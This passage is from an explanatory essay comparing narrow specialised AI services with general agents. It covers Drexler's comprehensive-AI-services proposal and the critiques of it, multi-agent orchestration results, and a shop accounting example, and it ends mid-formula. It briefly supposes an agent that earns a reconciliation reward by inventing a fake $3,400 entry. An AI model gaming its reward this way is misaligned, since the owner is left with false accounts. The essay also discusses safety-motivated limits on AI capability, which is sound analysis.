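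Separate specialists are sometimes worth keeping. DeepSeek trained one variant of V3.2, called Speciale, only on reasoning and let it reason at greater length. The company reports that Speciale reached gold-medal level at the 2025 mathematics and informatics olympiads and surpassed GPT-5, while the general version performed about as well as GPT-5. Speciale's longer answers made it more expensive to run. Small specialists can also be cheaper to run, an advantage they would lose if merged into a large model.

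For most other work, the published results suggest that keeping specialised models separate is a disadvantage, because a rival can merge its own into a general model that is close to the best available on some kinds of work. In Xiaomi's own tests, the merged MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored slightly higher than Claude Opus 5 on automating office software (53.1 against 50.3) and slightly lower on long programming tasks (71.9 against 74.0).

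A developer that decides against merging its specialised models would also have to stop others from merging them. Zhipu AI and DeepSeek both built general models from answers generated by their specialised models, so a customer who collected enough answers from each of a developer's specialised models could try the same.

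## Drexler's case for services instead of a general agent

A developer has less reason to merge its narrow systems into one agent if together they can already do a general agent's work. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler argued that such a group could do everything people want from a general agent. Hubinger referred readers to this argument when he doubted that narrow systems could compete on performance. Drexler wrote the report at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, mostly between 2016 and 2018, before companies had built general products on large language models.

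Drexler proposed comprehensive AI services, a growing collection of systems that each perform some task and together can perform any task. He argued against a picture of advanced AI in which one system improves itself until it outdoes people at everything, then pursues its own goals in the world. He called such a system an artificial general intelligence (AGI) agent.

### Intelligence in the collection

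Drexler uses "service" to mean a task that a system performs for a client using limited time and resources. The client can be a person or another program. For example, a shop's refund agent serves the shop, but it is a client when it sends a message in Polish to a translation service.

Drexler points out that people call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for solving hard problems. An expert who could no longer form new memories would still be an expert. AI developers routinely separate learning from problem-solving by using a training process to do the learning, after which the released system can stay fixed. A collection of services can therefore be generally intelligent without any one service having every skill, as long as its development processes can produce any skill a client needs.

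Drexler pictures all possible tasks as a space that services cover like tiles on a floor. Some services would be broad and use narrower ones. For example, an aircraft-design service might use separate services for physics, language and planning.

### A service that builds services

No fixed collection of services can cover every task, so Drexler's argument depends heavily on a service that develops new ones. Suppose the online shop wants to predict which orders customers will send back, and no existing service can. A development service would discuss the request with the shop, including how to handle missing data, and suggest designs. It would then build a system, perhaps from existing components, test it, monitor it in use and upgrade it. Drexler expected people to stay involved, but to move gradually from technical work to describing tasks and judging results.

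This would remove the main obstacle to building specialist systems for rare tasks, which is the cost of instructions, testing and staff time. But a system that can discuss any business problem, choose a design and recognise good results needs very broad knowledge. Drexler would split the job among several services, but today's developers would probably use a general language model for most of them. A cheap development service would then make narrow products affordable by using a general model to develop them.

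### Why Drexler saw little value in an AGI agent

Drexler argues that advances in AI will let developers automate human tasks one by one. The remaining tasks in AI research are human tasks, so developers can automate those too, and each one they automate speeds up work on the rest. He cites programs from 2017 that searched for better neural-network designs and training algorithms, though people still had to define what the programs searched through.

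Drexler argues that automated AI research doesn't require any system to modify itself, because fixed systems can build other fixed systems. He describes agents as "useful products, not necessary components" of this research. In *Comments on CAIS* (comprehensive AI services), Richard Ngo (2019) sees a parallel with nanotechnology, where Drexler advocated precise manufacturing instead of machines that copy themselves.

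Drexler argued that a system able to improve itself until it outdid people at everything would first have to be very good at AI development. Its owners could use that skill to build whatever services they wanted, and would have no practical reason to confine it to a single agent. He thought the agent would also be harder to build, since it would need the same abilities as the collection of services plus a way to combine them in one autonomous system.

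Part of this conclusion is true by definition. Drexler defines comprehensive AI services to include a "seamless interface" that coordinates the other services and behaves as a well-controlled general agent would. He writes that anyone who claims an agent could do more has either misunderstood the model or thinks it infeasible. So no one can refute the report's claim about what services could do in principle, but a buyer also needs to know what they would cost and how well they would work.

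Drexler's best argument about cost is that copies of a system can share experience. If N copies work at once and send their records to a central developer, they gather a given amount of experience in 1/N of the time, and each bears 1/N of the training cost. Suppose an unusual kind of refund fraud appears once in 10,000 requests. A shop with 50 requests a day would see it about every 200 days, but a supplier whose agent serves a thousand such shops would see it about five times a day and could correct the agent for all of them.

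Drexler's example was self-driving cars, which learn from the whole fleet's driving. The argument works against an agent that learns alone, as a person does, but not against a general model with millions of users, because its developer can pool experience in the same way and across many kinds of task.

### How a request would reach a service

With thousands of services, a client needs a way to find the right one. Drexler proposed using embeddings, as code-search tools do. The system would represent tasks and services as lists of numbers in the same mathematical space, then look for the services closest to the client's request.

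Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers without simple meanings, but this example uses only two. The first measures how much a task concerns customer payments, and the second measures how much it concerns legal wording. The refund service is at (0.9, 0.2) and the contract service is at (0.2, 0.9). A customer's request for a refund for a broken parcel might be at (0.8, 0.3). That point is 0.14 from the refund service and 0.85 from the contract service, so the request goes to the refund service.

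Suppose the shop asks whether it can make a supplier pay for the refunds on faulty kettles. That request might be at (0.6, 0.6), which is 0.5 from both services, so neither qualifies if the system accepts only matches within 0.3. A coordinating service could split the question between the two, or the system could pass it to a development service. Drexler proposed matching new tasks to development services by closeness too, so a request for a new legal tool would go to a service that builds legal tools.

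A close match between a request and a service shows that the service deals with the right subject, but not that it does the job well. To judge that, the system would also need test results or records of past work. It would sometimes have to ask the client what the request meant, and Drexler lists interpreting requests and asking for clarification among the jobs services would do. Matching also leaves a record of which services each job used, and he expected this record to help developers find faults.

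### Services and narrow reward-modelled systems

Like Hubinger's narrow systems, Drexler's services each have a bounded task and keep training separate from use. Drexler also wanted models that predict human approval. A reward model does this for one task, but the model Drexler imagined is closer to a general model judge. It would be trained on news, history, fiction, law and much else, and other services could consult it before acting on a plan.

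The two proposals differ most in how much a system may know. Hubinger's narrow system halts when an input is too unlike its training inputs. Drexler's favourite example of a service is a translator with deep knowledge of psychology, history, chemistry and engineering, because a chemistry textbook is easier to translate for someone who understands chemistry. The translator has the narrow task of turning text in one language into text in another, but its training is as broad as possible. When a request falls outside every service's task, the collection of services can build a new one instead of leaving the case to a person.

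Services can also be agents. In a 2018 talk also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler said he would call a system an agent if it plans, interacts with the world, and is best thought of as directed toward goals. Many services people want, such as self-driving cars, fit that description. He did not object to them as long as their goals were bounded.

By this standard, much of what companies now sell as general agents counts as a service. When a user gives Claude Code a job, a fixed version of the model works on it and stops. The model is general and fairly autonomous, but it doesn't rewrite itself or pursue its own goals over years. So Drexler's claim that AGI agents add no compelling value doesn't imply that a hundred narrow systems can compete with one such product, which is the comparison that matters for Hubinger's proposal.

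### Can separate services match an integrated system?

Ngo expected AI services to replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single system that could do nearly all of them. For example, a service might imitate lawyers well enough to do most of their work without understanding the law as they do. But he doubted that these services would stay ahead of a single general system. He argued that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something "competitive with unified agents".

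He gave writing his own comments as an example of a job that is hard to divide. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind while he wrote, and that impression changed as he went along and drew on much of what he already knew. He could not see how one service would understand the ideas and another write the essay. He argued that if people have to specify or even understand what passes between the parts, the result will be less competitive than a system that learns its own internal divisions. He also noted that people use the same mental abilities for most tasks, so it might be more efficient to combine services that all need those abilities.

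Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, made a similar objection in 2019. He argued that, with enough computing power, data and model capacity, a single integrated system will outperform a transparent collection of modules on any particular task. He pointed to computer vision and language processing, where systems trained end to end, meaning as a whole on the final task, had overtaken systems that engineers assembled from parts. He conceded that the assembled systems would probably cope better with situations unlike their training.

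Drexler replied that end-to-end training needs a single task with a beginning and an end, and that general ability is not such a task. In his 2018 talk he imagined training one system in organic chemistry, ancient Greek and the control of tennis-playing robots, and asked, "What's the reward function, and why do we think of that as one task?" He also told Shah that whatever integrates the skills inside an agent could integrate separate services too. For example, services could exchange embeddings instead of words, or developers could jointly train two services that often worked together. He expected few direct links between subjects as distant as organic chemistry and ancient Greek.

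Developers have since found a practical way to handle the question about the reward function by giving each task its own grader and training one model on all of them, as Xiaomi did in the joint round for MiMo-V2.6. Because GRPO compares attempts only within a task, the scores for chemistry and Greek don't need a common scale. The weak transfer to logic puzzles and database queries suggests Drexler was right that skills often need their own training, but a single model can receive all of that training.

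His suggestion about linking services more closely is a better answer to Ngo, but it gives up some of the advantages of services. Shah replied that closer integration makes it harder to tell what information each service has and what it does. Replacing one service without retraining the services linked to it would also be harder. Shah thought the sparse links between subjects might reflect the limits of human minds, but admitted that he didn't know how to argue the point further.

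Two years later Shah restated his objection, leaving more room for services. He argued that harder tasks require more data, model capacity and computing power before an integrated system outperforms a structured collection of services. At any given time, the collections should therefore do best on the most complex work. As those resources grow, integrated systems should gradually take over that work, while people find still harder work for the collections.

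OpenAI's programming systems fit this pattern, since o3 learned to do part of what o1-ioi's hand-designed procedure did. Structure still helps with tasks at the limit of what models can do, as the multi-session workflow for research-level proofs showed, but that workflow combined sessions of a general model, not narrow systems. Shah's argument implies that structured systems will remain useful, but not that narrow training will.

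### Unfamiliar problems and general judgement

The blogger Scott Alexander (2019), in *Book Review*, explained Drexler's idea with an analogy. Evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one human body, but engineers built the car, the crane and the gun separately and did better at each. He found the idea convincing enough to regret not having thought of it himself, though several points puzzled him.

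One question was how a service would handle a problem with few past examples, such as planning a defence against a nuclear attack. People use common sense for such problems, which they seem to get from knowing a little about thousands of subjects. According to Alexander, Drexler answered that such work may need new kinds of AI that have broad models of the world and can learn as they work, but that these could still be services. Such systems would fit the definition of a service but would be less specialised. A narrow system trained on learned rewards would need labelled examples of nuclear attacks, or at least very good simulations of them.

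Alexander also wondered whether agents might be easier to train than services. If developers train a system in a simulated world until it can handle many kinds of problems, it may acquire drives like an animal's, whether or not anyone wants them. He also asked whether systems that choose what to read or investigate next would eventually outperform those that don't. A bounded research service could make such choices too, so this argument supports autonomy more than generality.

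Ngo raised a related problem with coordinating services. Combining them to do an unfamiliar job requires a broad understanding of the world, and carrying out a long plan requires overseeing it throughout. An overseer trained to do this for any job would look much like the general agent the services were meant to replace. Ngo guessed that Drexler would split the overseer into smaller services too. If so, they disagreed about how competitive those smaller services would be.

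### Pressure from rivals and armies

Even if services are good enough, a company or army might build a general agent to gain an advantage. Alexander imagined a factory planner, built with 2019 technology, that learns from past attempts and gives people plans that make them 10% more effective. A true agent could go far beyond its examples, so he expected "pressure to build the Bostromian agent eventually", meaning the kind of superintelligent agent described by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Alexander said he didn't understand why Drexler disagreed.

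Drexler's reason depends on the difference between tactics and strategy. In a battle or a market, a system may have to react faster than a person can, so he expected people to hand over tactical control despite the risks. Strategy moves more slowly and has higher stakes, and people can evaluate advice before they act on it. In his talk, he gave the example of a military commander who could ask for several excellent plans that strike different balances between damage to enemy forces, harm to civilians and international opinion, then choose one. He thought leaders would insist on making that choice themselves because they would not want to give up their power.

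Ngo doubted that this arrangement would last in business, because a company would have no reason to keep paying a chief executive who couldn't improve on an AI's strategic advice or on another AI's execution of it. He expected firms to combine their narrow systems into one that makes decisions and acts, perhaps with an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

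Peter McCluskey, who reviewed Drexler's report in January 2019, guessed that if a research system had to let people check each part of a plan to cure cancer, the cure might arrive hours or months later than it would from an unsupervised agent. He thought most people would accept that delay, and he could not think of a realistic case where such a delay would create a strong incentive to use a general agent. One reader offered high-speed share trading as a counterexample, since programs there already act faster than anyone can supervise. McCluskey also worried about military AI.

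High-speed trading shows that competition can remove people from decisions, but the programs involved are highly specialised, so the pressure there is for autonomy rather than generality. Generality becomes valuable when a job crosses many fields and handovers between services cause delays or lose information, which may well be true of running a company or a military campaign. Drexler's answer about leaders who keep their authority doesn't address those handovers, since either a general agent or a collection of services could prepare the commander's list of plans.

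### What Drexler changed in 2023

Drexler reviewed his report in 2023, after the release of GPT-4. He thought its general account still fitted well, although the technology had turned out very different from anything he expected. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services. Instead, a single language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions, and developers could adapt it to a task with further training or just a prompt. He concluded that generality makes specialisation easier.

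Drexler wrote that language models had significantly but not decisively weakened his claim that a general agent would be harder to build than a collection of services, because they showed that one system can have many abilities. He now thought general agents were more directly achievable than he had previously believed, and he considered their development likely.

Drexler still knew of no persuasive argument that a powerful unitary agent would be more useful or safer than an equally capable organisation of task-focused agents. He attributed the unitary agent's appeal to habit, institutional inertia, a tendency to imagine AI as a person, and bragging rights.

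Drexler assumes much of what Ngo and Shah dispute when he uses the phrase "equally capable". He also doesn't discuss the savings from joint training, though these are modest and depend on the tasks. In his revised view, he largely accepts Barnett's argument that automating each further task takes few resources with a shared model.

Drexler also expected the most versatile services to interpret people's wishes, coordinate other models, and eventually work much like a well-behaved general agent. A customer might then see little difference between the two, though developers would build, inspect and upgrade them differently.

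### Narrow training and narrow roles

Much of Drexler's case still holds if the same general model fills every role. It can translate in one session and review contracts in the next, with different instructions, files and permissions each time. People can still choose between the plans it offers, and a company can still record every request that passes from one role to another. Automated AI research needs only fixed systems that help build their successors, and a general model can help build its successor as well as a narrow one can. A development service could produce a new service by writing a prompt, at almost no cost.

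Drexler wanted services to compete, with independent systems proposing solutions, criticising them and looking for faults. Using one model as both designer and critic is not enough, because the two roles may share blind spots, as two sets of model judges did with NVIDIA's olympiad proofs. A company that wants independent checks should use models with different training, but each can be general.

Narrow training matters most for reducing running costs and limiting what a system can do. Drexler argued that strong optimisation for one task removes everything irrelevant to it, so an optimised component would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". A small model trained to handle a shop's refunds quickly comes close to this, whereas a large general model instructed to handle refunds keeps its other abilities, and the shop pays to run all of them.

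Drexler's case therefore supports Hubinger's proposal less than it first appears to. Drexler gives good reasons to organise AI work as bounded jobs with clear responsibilities, but most of them apply equally to a general model. A developer who wants to train a separate system for each job still has to justify the expense with lower running costs, better results or tighter limits on what the system can do.

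## Routing and coordinating specialised models

Drexler's collection of services needs a router to choose a model for each request, and an orchestrator for jobs that need several services. The orchestrator splits a job into parts, gives each part to a model or tool, and combines the results. Both the router and the orchestrator cost money and make mistakes, so a collection of good specialised models can still be a worse product than one general agent.

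### Sending each request to one model

A router estimates how likely each model is to handle a request correctly, weighs that against the model's cost, and sends the request to the best choice. Suppose a mistake costs the online shop $2. On an ordinary refund request, the refund agent is right 95% of the time and costs 0.2 cents, while a large general model is right 97% of the time and costs 6 cents. The expected cost, counting mistakes and computing, is 10.2 cents with the refund agent and 12 cents with the general model, so the router should pick the refund agent. On a complicated request, the refund agent might be right 80% of the time and the general model 93%. The expected costs are then 40.2 cents and 20 cents, so the router should pick the general model.

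The router has to estimate each model's chance of success before any of them tries the job. A complaint that looks ordinary may have a legal threat in its last line. If the router picks the wrong specialist 3% of the time, and the wrong specialist always fails, then specialists that are right 95% of the time on their own tasks produce a system that is right about 92% of the time. A general agent that is right 93% of the time would do better, even though each specialist beats it on that specialist's own task.

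A developer can also let the cheap model try first and pass the request to the expensive one if the answer fails a check. If 30% of requests go to the expensive model, the average computing cost is 2 cents instead of 6, plus the cost of the check. But the customer receives any bad answer that the check misses.

A router doesn't help with a job that needs two specialists at once, such as working out whether a shop can make its supplier pay for refunds on faulty kettles.

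### Splitting a job among several models

For the kettles, an orchestrator would first write a plan. It might have a database model add up the refunds, a contract model find the warranty clause, and a writing model draft a letter. It would give each model the information it needs, check the results for anything missing, and combine them. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes one such system, TaskMatrix.AI, in which a general model outlines a solution and the system matches some of the parts to existing specialised models.

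Each of these steps can fail. The plan may leave out the deadline for warranty claims. The orchestrator may send the warranty question to the refund agent, which has the shop's returns policy but not the supplier's contract. The orchestrator may also send the contract model a report that the kettles were faulty, but leave out that customers had damaged half of them. The letter may then claim the full amount, and if nothing checks it against the refund records, the orchestrator will treat the job as finished.

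Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, analysed 1,642 records of runs from seven multi-agent frameworks. They sorted the failures into 14 types in three groups: poor design of roles and instructions, misunderstandings between agents, and inadequate checking of results. The systems failed on 41% to 86.7% of their tasks. The systems used models from the GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 generation, so these rates are out of date, but similar mistakes still occur. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes teams of agents that had to estimate probabilities. One team worked in sequence and reached a confident estimate because the later agents never checked whether the earlier ones had found real evidence. In another team, the other agents' criticism suppressed a correct minority view.

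Such failures are hard to notice. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, found that faulty runs often finish without an error message. Models used as judges could give different explanations of what had gone wrong, even when given both the system's answer and the correct one.

### How errors add up over a chain

Suppose a job has ten steps and each one succeeds 95% of the time. If the errors are independent and nothing checks the results, the probability that the whole job succeeds is

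0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

Four jobs in ten fail, although each step looks reliable by itself. Each step would have to succeed about 99.5% of the time for the system to complete 95% of the jobs.

Checking changes this considerably. Let s be the success rate of a step and c the share of wrong results that a checker catches. If the model gets one more try at each result the checker rejects, the step now succeeds with probability

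s + (1 − s) × c × s

If the model gets each step right 95% of the time and a checker catches 80% of its errors, each step succeeds 98.8% of the time after checking, and the ten-step job succeeds 89% of the time. A checker that catches only 30% of errors raises the job's success rate to 69%. Checkers also reject good work. If the checker that catches 80% of errors wrongly rejects 5% of correct results, the job's success rate falls from 89% to about 87%, and the model has to repeat more steps.

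The developer could instead run each step three times and take the majority result. If the errors are independent, each step succeeds 99.3% of the time and the whole job 93% of the time, for about three times the price. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes this kind of redundancy, in which agents reach a consensus on small steps. But copies of one model tend to repeat the same mistakes, so the gain is probably smaller unless the developer mixes models with different training.

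Assuming that errors are independent can underestimate or overestimate the chain's reliability. If all the errors fall on the same difficult 5% of jobs, the ten-step chain still succeeds 95% of the time. If a wrong early result makes later steps more likely to fail, the outcome depends on how far the mistake spreads before something detects it.

In experiments by Cemri and colleagues, giving agents clearer roles raised success by 9.4%, and adding a verification step raised it by 15.6%. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues that checking each component cannot replace checking the whole system, because components that all work as designed can still fail together. The database model might add up the kettle refunds correctly and the contract model might find the right clause, but the total could include kettles that the shop bought before the contract began. A checker would need to understand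 both refunds and contracts to catch that error.

The same arithmetic applies to a general agent that takes ten steps alone. The agent can see everything it did earlier, whereas each member of a team sees only what the others pass on. But team members can work in parallel and check one another.

### When several agents beat one

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, measured which of these effects is larger. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and team design, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team: agents that worked separately while a program joined their answers without comparing them, agents that debated, agents with an orchestrator, and agents with an orchestrator and some direct discussion. The researchers kept the tools and instructions the same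 and gave a single agent about as much computation as a whole team.

The table shows average success rates.

| Task | One agent | Team with orchestrator | Best kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 63.1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 50.6% | 51.1% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |
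| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 34.6% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents because one can study regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations. The Minecraft tasks, however, are short sequences in which each move depends on the last. A single agent could craft an item in three moves, but an orchestrator assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, so the team used its limited computation on messages.

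Averaged over all tasks and kinds of team, working together had almost no effect on performance (−0.3%). Teams with an orchestrator took about 28 turns per task, compared with 7 for a single agent, and achieved less than a third as many successes per thousand tokens. The number of turns rose faster than the number of agents. A curve fitted to small teams predicts about 157 turns for a team of ten, although that is well beyond most of the data. A large collection of specialists avoids this problem if each job uses only a few of them.

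Kim and colleagues found that extra agents tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. A formula based on this and other measurements correctly predicted the best design for 87% of held-out cases. The office tasks are a partial exception, since debating teams did slightly better than the single agent there even though it scored well above 45%. The software and command-line results are rough because each combination attempted only 20 tasks. If the threshold holds for newer models, fewer jobs will benefit from a team as single agents improve.

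They also report that teams without checking amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with an orchestrator. These numbers estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, not the increase in failed tasks. A single agent failed 53% of tasks, teams with an orchestrator failed 54%, and teams without checking failed 63%.

### Teams of specialists and copies of one model

In their main experiment, Kim and colleagues ran every agent in a team on the same general model and gave each agent a different role in its instructions. The large gain in financial analysis therefore came from dividing the work. A company could get the same gain by running several sessions of one general model, without training any specialists.

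The researchers also tried 13 mixed teams on web research. Mixed teams with an orchestrator scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams of only the stronger model. Mixed teams that debated scored 2 points higher, which the researchers attribute largely to the stronger member. In a related comparison, teams did better with strong workers under a weak orchestrator than with weak workers under a strong one. This suggests investing in good specialists, but the models in these teams differed in general ability rather than in subject specialism. The researchers left teams of fine-tuned specialists to future work.

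Other results from 2026 show a similar imbalance. The multi-session workflow for research-level proofs used one general model, while NVIDIA's olympiad system, which included two specialised models, did worse than a single general model. Developers of general agents can therefore also use the best-supported kind of coordination.

### A small model that directs larger ones

NVIDIA has trained an orchestrator that is much smaller than some of the models it directs. In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) started from Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. In each of up to 50 turns, the orchestrator reasons through the problem, calls a tool and receives the result. The tools include web search, a program for running code, specialised models for mathematics and coding, and large general models such as GPT-5.

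The orchestrator learns each model's abilities from a written description. The researchers produced each description by having the model attempt ten sample tasks and asking another language model to describe its performance. During training they varied the available tools and their prices so that the orchestrator could not memorise which tool to call.

Reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers, low cost, speed and respect for the user's preferences among tools. A failed attempt scored 0 however cheap it was. Suppose the user gives correctness a weight of 1 and cost a weight of 0.5, and the attempts at a task cost between 4 and 20 cents. A successful attempt that costs 8 cents is three-quarters of the way from the highest cost to the lowest, so it scores 1 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 1.375. A successful attempt that costs 20 cents scores 1, so training makes the cheaper approach more likely.

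The table gives percentage scores on three tests, with the average cost per question on the first two.

| System | Difficult exam questions | Factual research | Customer service with tools | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with basic tools | 35.1 | 74.0 | 77.7 | 30.2 cents |
| GPT-5 directing other models | 21.2 | 57.5 | 62.3 | 17.8 cents |
| Qwen3-8B with basic tools | 4.7 | 26.5 | 40.7 | 1.3 cents |
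| Qwen3-8B directing other models | 30.6 | 68.9 | 72.3 | 27.6 cents |
| Trained orchestrator | 37.1 | 76.3 | 80.2 | 9.2 cents |

Most of the small model's improvement on the exam questions came from access to better models, which raised its score from 4.7% to 30.6%. Training added another 6.5 points and cut the cost by two-thirds. Orchestrators need this training because models without it delegated poorly. GPT-5 passed most of its work to the weaker GPT-5-mini and did worse than it had alone, while Qwen3-8B relied heavily on GPT-5.

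The trained orchestrator saved 21 cents per question compared with GPT-5 using basic tools. If it cost as much to build as the refund agent, $60,000, it would pay for itself after about 286,000 questions. But its lead in accuracy is small, and OpenAI reports that GPT-5 scored 84.2% on the customer-service test, a result that Su and colleagues could not reproduce.

This system also depends on the general models it was supposed to improve on. It called GPT-5 in about 40% of the customer service steps, and GPT-5 judged answers during training. With a different set of models that excluded GPT-5, the orchestrator still beat other orchestrators but scored only 22.0% on the exam questions and 48.8% on customer service. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the models in the new set, had scored 19.8% and 46.0% with only basic tools. A good orchestrator can save a lot of money and add some accuracy, but it can't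 make up for the loss of a strong model.

### The case for small models inside agents

Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues (2025) argue in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* that agents waste money by using a large general model for every call. An agent's instructions and software usually limit the model to a few repetitive jobs, such as extracting an order number, choosing a tool or filling in a form. A small model fine-tuned for one of these jobs should be good enough. They define a small model as one that can run on an ordinary consumer device, which in 2025 included most models below 10 billion parameters. They estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters is 10 to 30 times cheaper to run than one with 70 to 175 billion. A specialist can also learn a single output format, which helps because a program may break when it receives a format it doesn't expect.

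They describe how a company could make the change gradually:

1. Record the calls that the agent makes to the large model, and remove private information.
2. Group the calls into recurring tasks.
3. Fine-tune a small model for each task on 10,000 to 100,000 examples, which may include training it to imitate the large model.
4. Retrain the small models and the router as usage changes.

With 500,000 refund requests a year, the shop would record 10,000 examples in about a week. Training a small model on them is a cheap way to build a narrow system, but the small model learns mostly by imitating a general one, without a reward model for the task.

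The percentage saved across a whole agent is smaller than the percentage saved on a single call. According to Dubach's *NVIDIA Likes Small Language Models*, the paper's case studies estimate that small models could handle 40% to 70% of the calls in three open-source agents. If each small call costs a twentieth as much as a large one and all calls are otherwise equal, the total bill falls by 38% to 67%. The calls that still need a large model are probably longer than average, so the real saving would be lower.

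Belcak and colleagues consider the objection that a large model understands language better than a small one of the same generation, even on a narrow task. They reply that fine-tuning can bring the small model up to the required standard, and that agents break hard problems into parts simple enough for it. The code-search experiment supports this only in part, since its small specialists stayed far behind the largest general models. Another objection is that a company can keep one shared general model busy more easily than many specialised ones, which may cancel out the savings from using small models. They accept that this depends on the case and that "the jury is still out". They also accept that large models may win because the industry has already invested so much in them.

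The team works for NVIDIA, which uses the paper's argument to promote its own small models and the software for adapting them. NVIDIA can also profit from large models, because it sells the processors that run them. In Arize's *NVIDIA’s Peter Belcak Distills Why Small Language Models are the Future*, an account of a talk, Belcak describes the work as a position piece that brings together existing evidence. ToolOrchestra shares five authors with the paper, so it is not independent support.

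*Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey that supports the NVIDIA paper's position, recommends small models as the default and large ones for the hardest cases, such as decisions that affect safety. Arize's summary of the NVIDIA paper advises keeping a strong general model for deciding and planning. ToolOrchestra does nearly the opposite: a small model plans, and large models handle the difficult parts. Both arrangements keep a general model in the system.

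### Is an orchestrator a general agent?

A group of limited agents might become general even if none of its members does. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, call this the patchwork AGI hypothesis, where AGI means a system that can do any task people routinely do. In their example, a group of agents can produce a financial report that none of them could produce alone. An orchestrator asks one agent to find news and company filings, another to extract the figures, and a third to run calculations, then writes the summary itself.

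Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind expect economic pressure to push AI in this direction. The most capable models are too expensive for most tasks, so businesses often choose cheaper ones that are good enough. Even if the best models become much cheaper, specialised ones may still cost slightly less. Progress would then depend on better ways of directing work to the right agent. The researchers suggest that general ability could emerge gradually as agents gain skills, or suddenly when someone introduces a better orchestrator. It might not need a central orchestrator if agents can find one another and buy the skills they lack. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) draws on the hypothesis to argue that developers should monitor networks of agents as well as individual ones.

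This is probably the best way for narrow systems to match a general agent, because no single system would need every skill. But the paper argues only that this is possible and does not test it. Financial analysis is also the kind of work on which Kim's teams gained most, and those teams were copies of one general model. Tomašev and colleagues allow for such teams too, since their agents can differ in tools and software instead of training.

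A trained orchestrator with access to its tools fits the definition of a general autonomous agent. NVIDIA's small model could answer fewer than 5% of the exam questions with basic tools, yet the complete system outscored GPT-5. Ngo predicted that such an overseer would resemble a general agent. This seems right about the range of its work but less so about its skill, because a weak model can direct strong ones quite well. If all the workers were narrow, the orchestrator would probably need to be more capable, so that it could explain exactly what each one should do and notice mistakes outside any single worker's field.

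The rule that a narrow system should halt on unfamiliar inputs is also hard to apply to an orchestrator, whose purpose is to accept new combinations of work. A person could approve every handover instead. If a job has ten handovers and an employee paid $30 an hour spends two minutes approving each one, approval adds $10 to the job, far more than the computing costs.

A shop can use only narrow models if ordinary software runs them in a fixed order. One model reads the refund request, another applies the policy and a third writes the reply. This handles the most common jobs cheaply, but an employee still has to deal with anything else, such as working out who pays for an order of kettles.

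## Work that separate rewards do not cover

Even if a company bought a narrow system for every common, well-defined task, its employees would still have work to do. Some tasks come up too rarely to justify the cost of a narrow system. Others are new, so nobody has judged any examples of them yet. The goal of a job can change halfway through. When one system's output becomes another's input, someone has to notice any mismatch. Under Hubinger's rule, a narrow system halts on unfamiliar inputs, which leaves most of this work to people. If this work is valuable enough, developers have a reason to build general agents that can do it.

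### Closing a shop's monthly accounts

Suppose the online shop is closing its accounts for October. Its staff have to record every payment in the right month, estimate costs whose bills have not arrived, and report the month's profit to the owner. The table lists the steps, with invented hours for each.

| Step | Hours | Possible source of reward |
|---|---|---|
| Match bank payments to the shop's records | 12 | Matches that accountants confirmed in past months |
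| Record supplier invoices | 10 | Past invoices with corrected entries |
| Draft the standard report | 6 | A reward model trained on people's choices between drafts |
| Estimate bills that have not arrived | 4 | The real bill, a few weeks later |
| Trace unexplained differences | 4 | None that covers most causes |
| Record new kinds of transaction | 2 | None until someone has judged examples |
| Handle changed requests and check that the parts agree | 2 | None |

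The first four steps take 32 of the 40 hours, and each could have its own narrow system. The work in the other eight hours is harder to cover this way.

Suppose a shop's bank account holds $3,400 less than its records show. The shop may have paid a refund twice, the card company may be late with a payment, or someone may have mistyped an invoice. Each cause is rare and needs a different search. A developer could reward an agent for bringing the difference to zero, but the agent could earn the reward by inventing a $3,400 entry.

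In October the shop also sold its first gift cards. This money is not income yet, because the shop still owes goods to whoever holds the cards. A system trained only on ordinary sales would probably record it as income. An accountant who has never dealt with gift cards can work this out from the general rule that a shop earns income when it delivers the goods.

On the third day, the owner decides to apply for a loan, and the bank asks for the profit on each product line. The invoice system has put all delivery costs into one category, so someone has to divide them by product line. The system that drafts reports has learned to produce a report the owner no longer wants.

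The systems' records can also conflict even when each system does its own task correctly. A supplier credits the shop with $9,000 for faulty kettles on 30 October, and the invoice system records the credit that day. The shop approves its customers' refunds on 31 October but pays them on 2 November, when the payment system records them, so October's profit is $9,000 too high.

A developer could instead treat the whole monthly close as one task and train a system on complete sets of past accounts. One shop produces only twelve sets a year, but a supplier with a thousand customers could collect 12,000. But the system would have to read contracts, question employees and understand refunds, so it would need fairly general abilities even though its purpose was narrow.

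### What the last eight hours are worth

Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the most that partial automation can achieve:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

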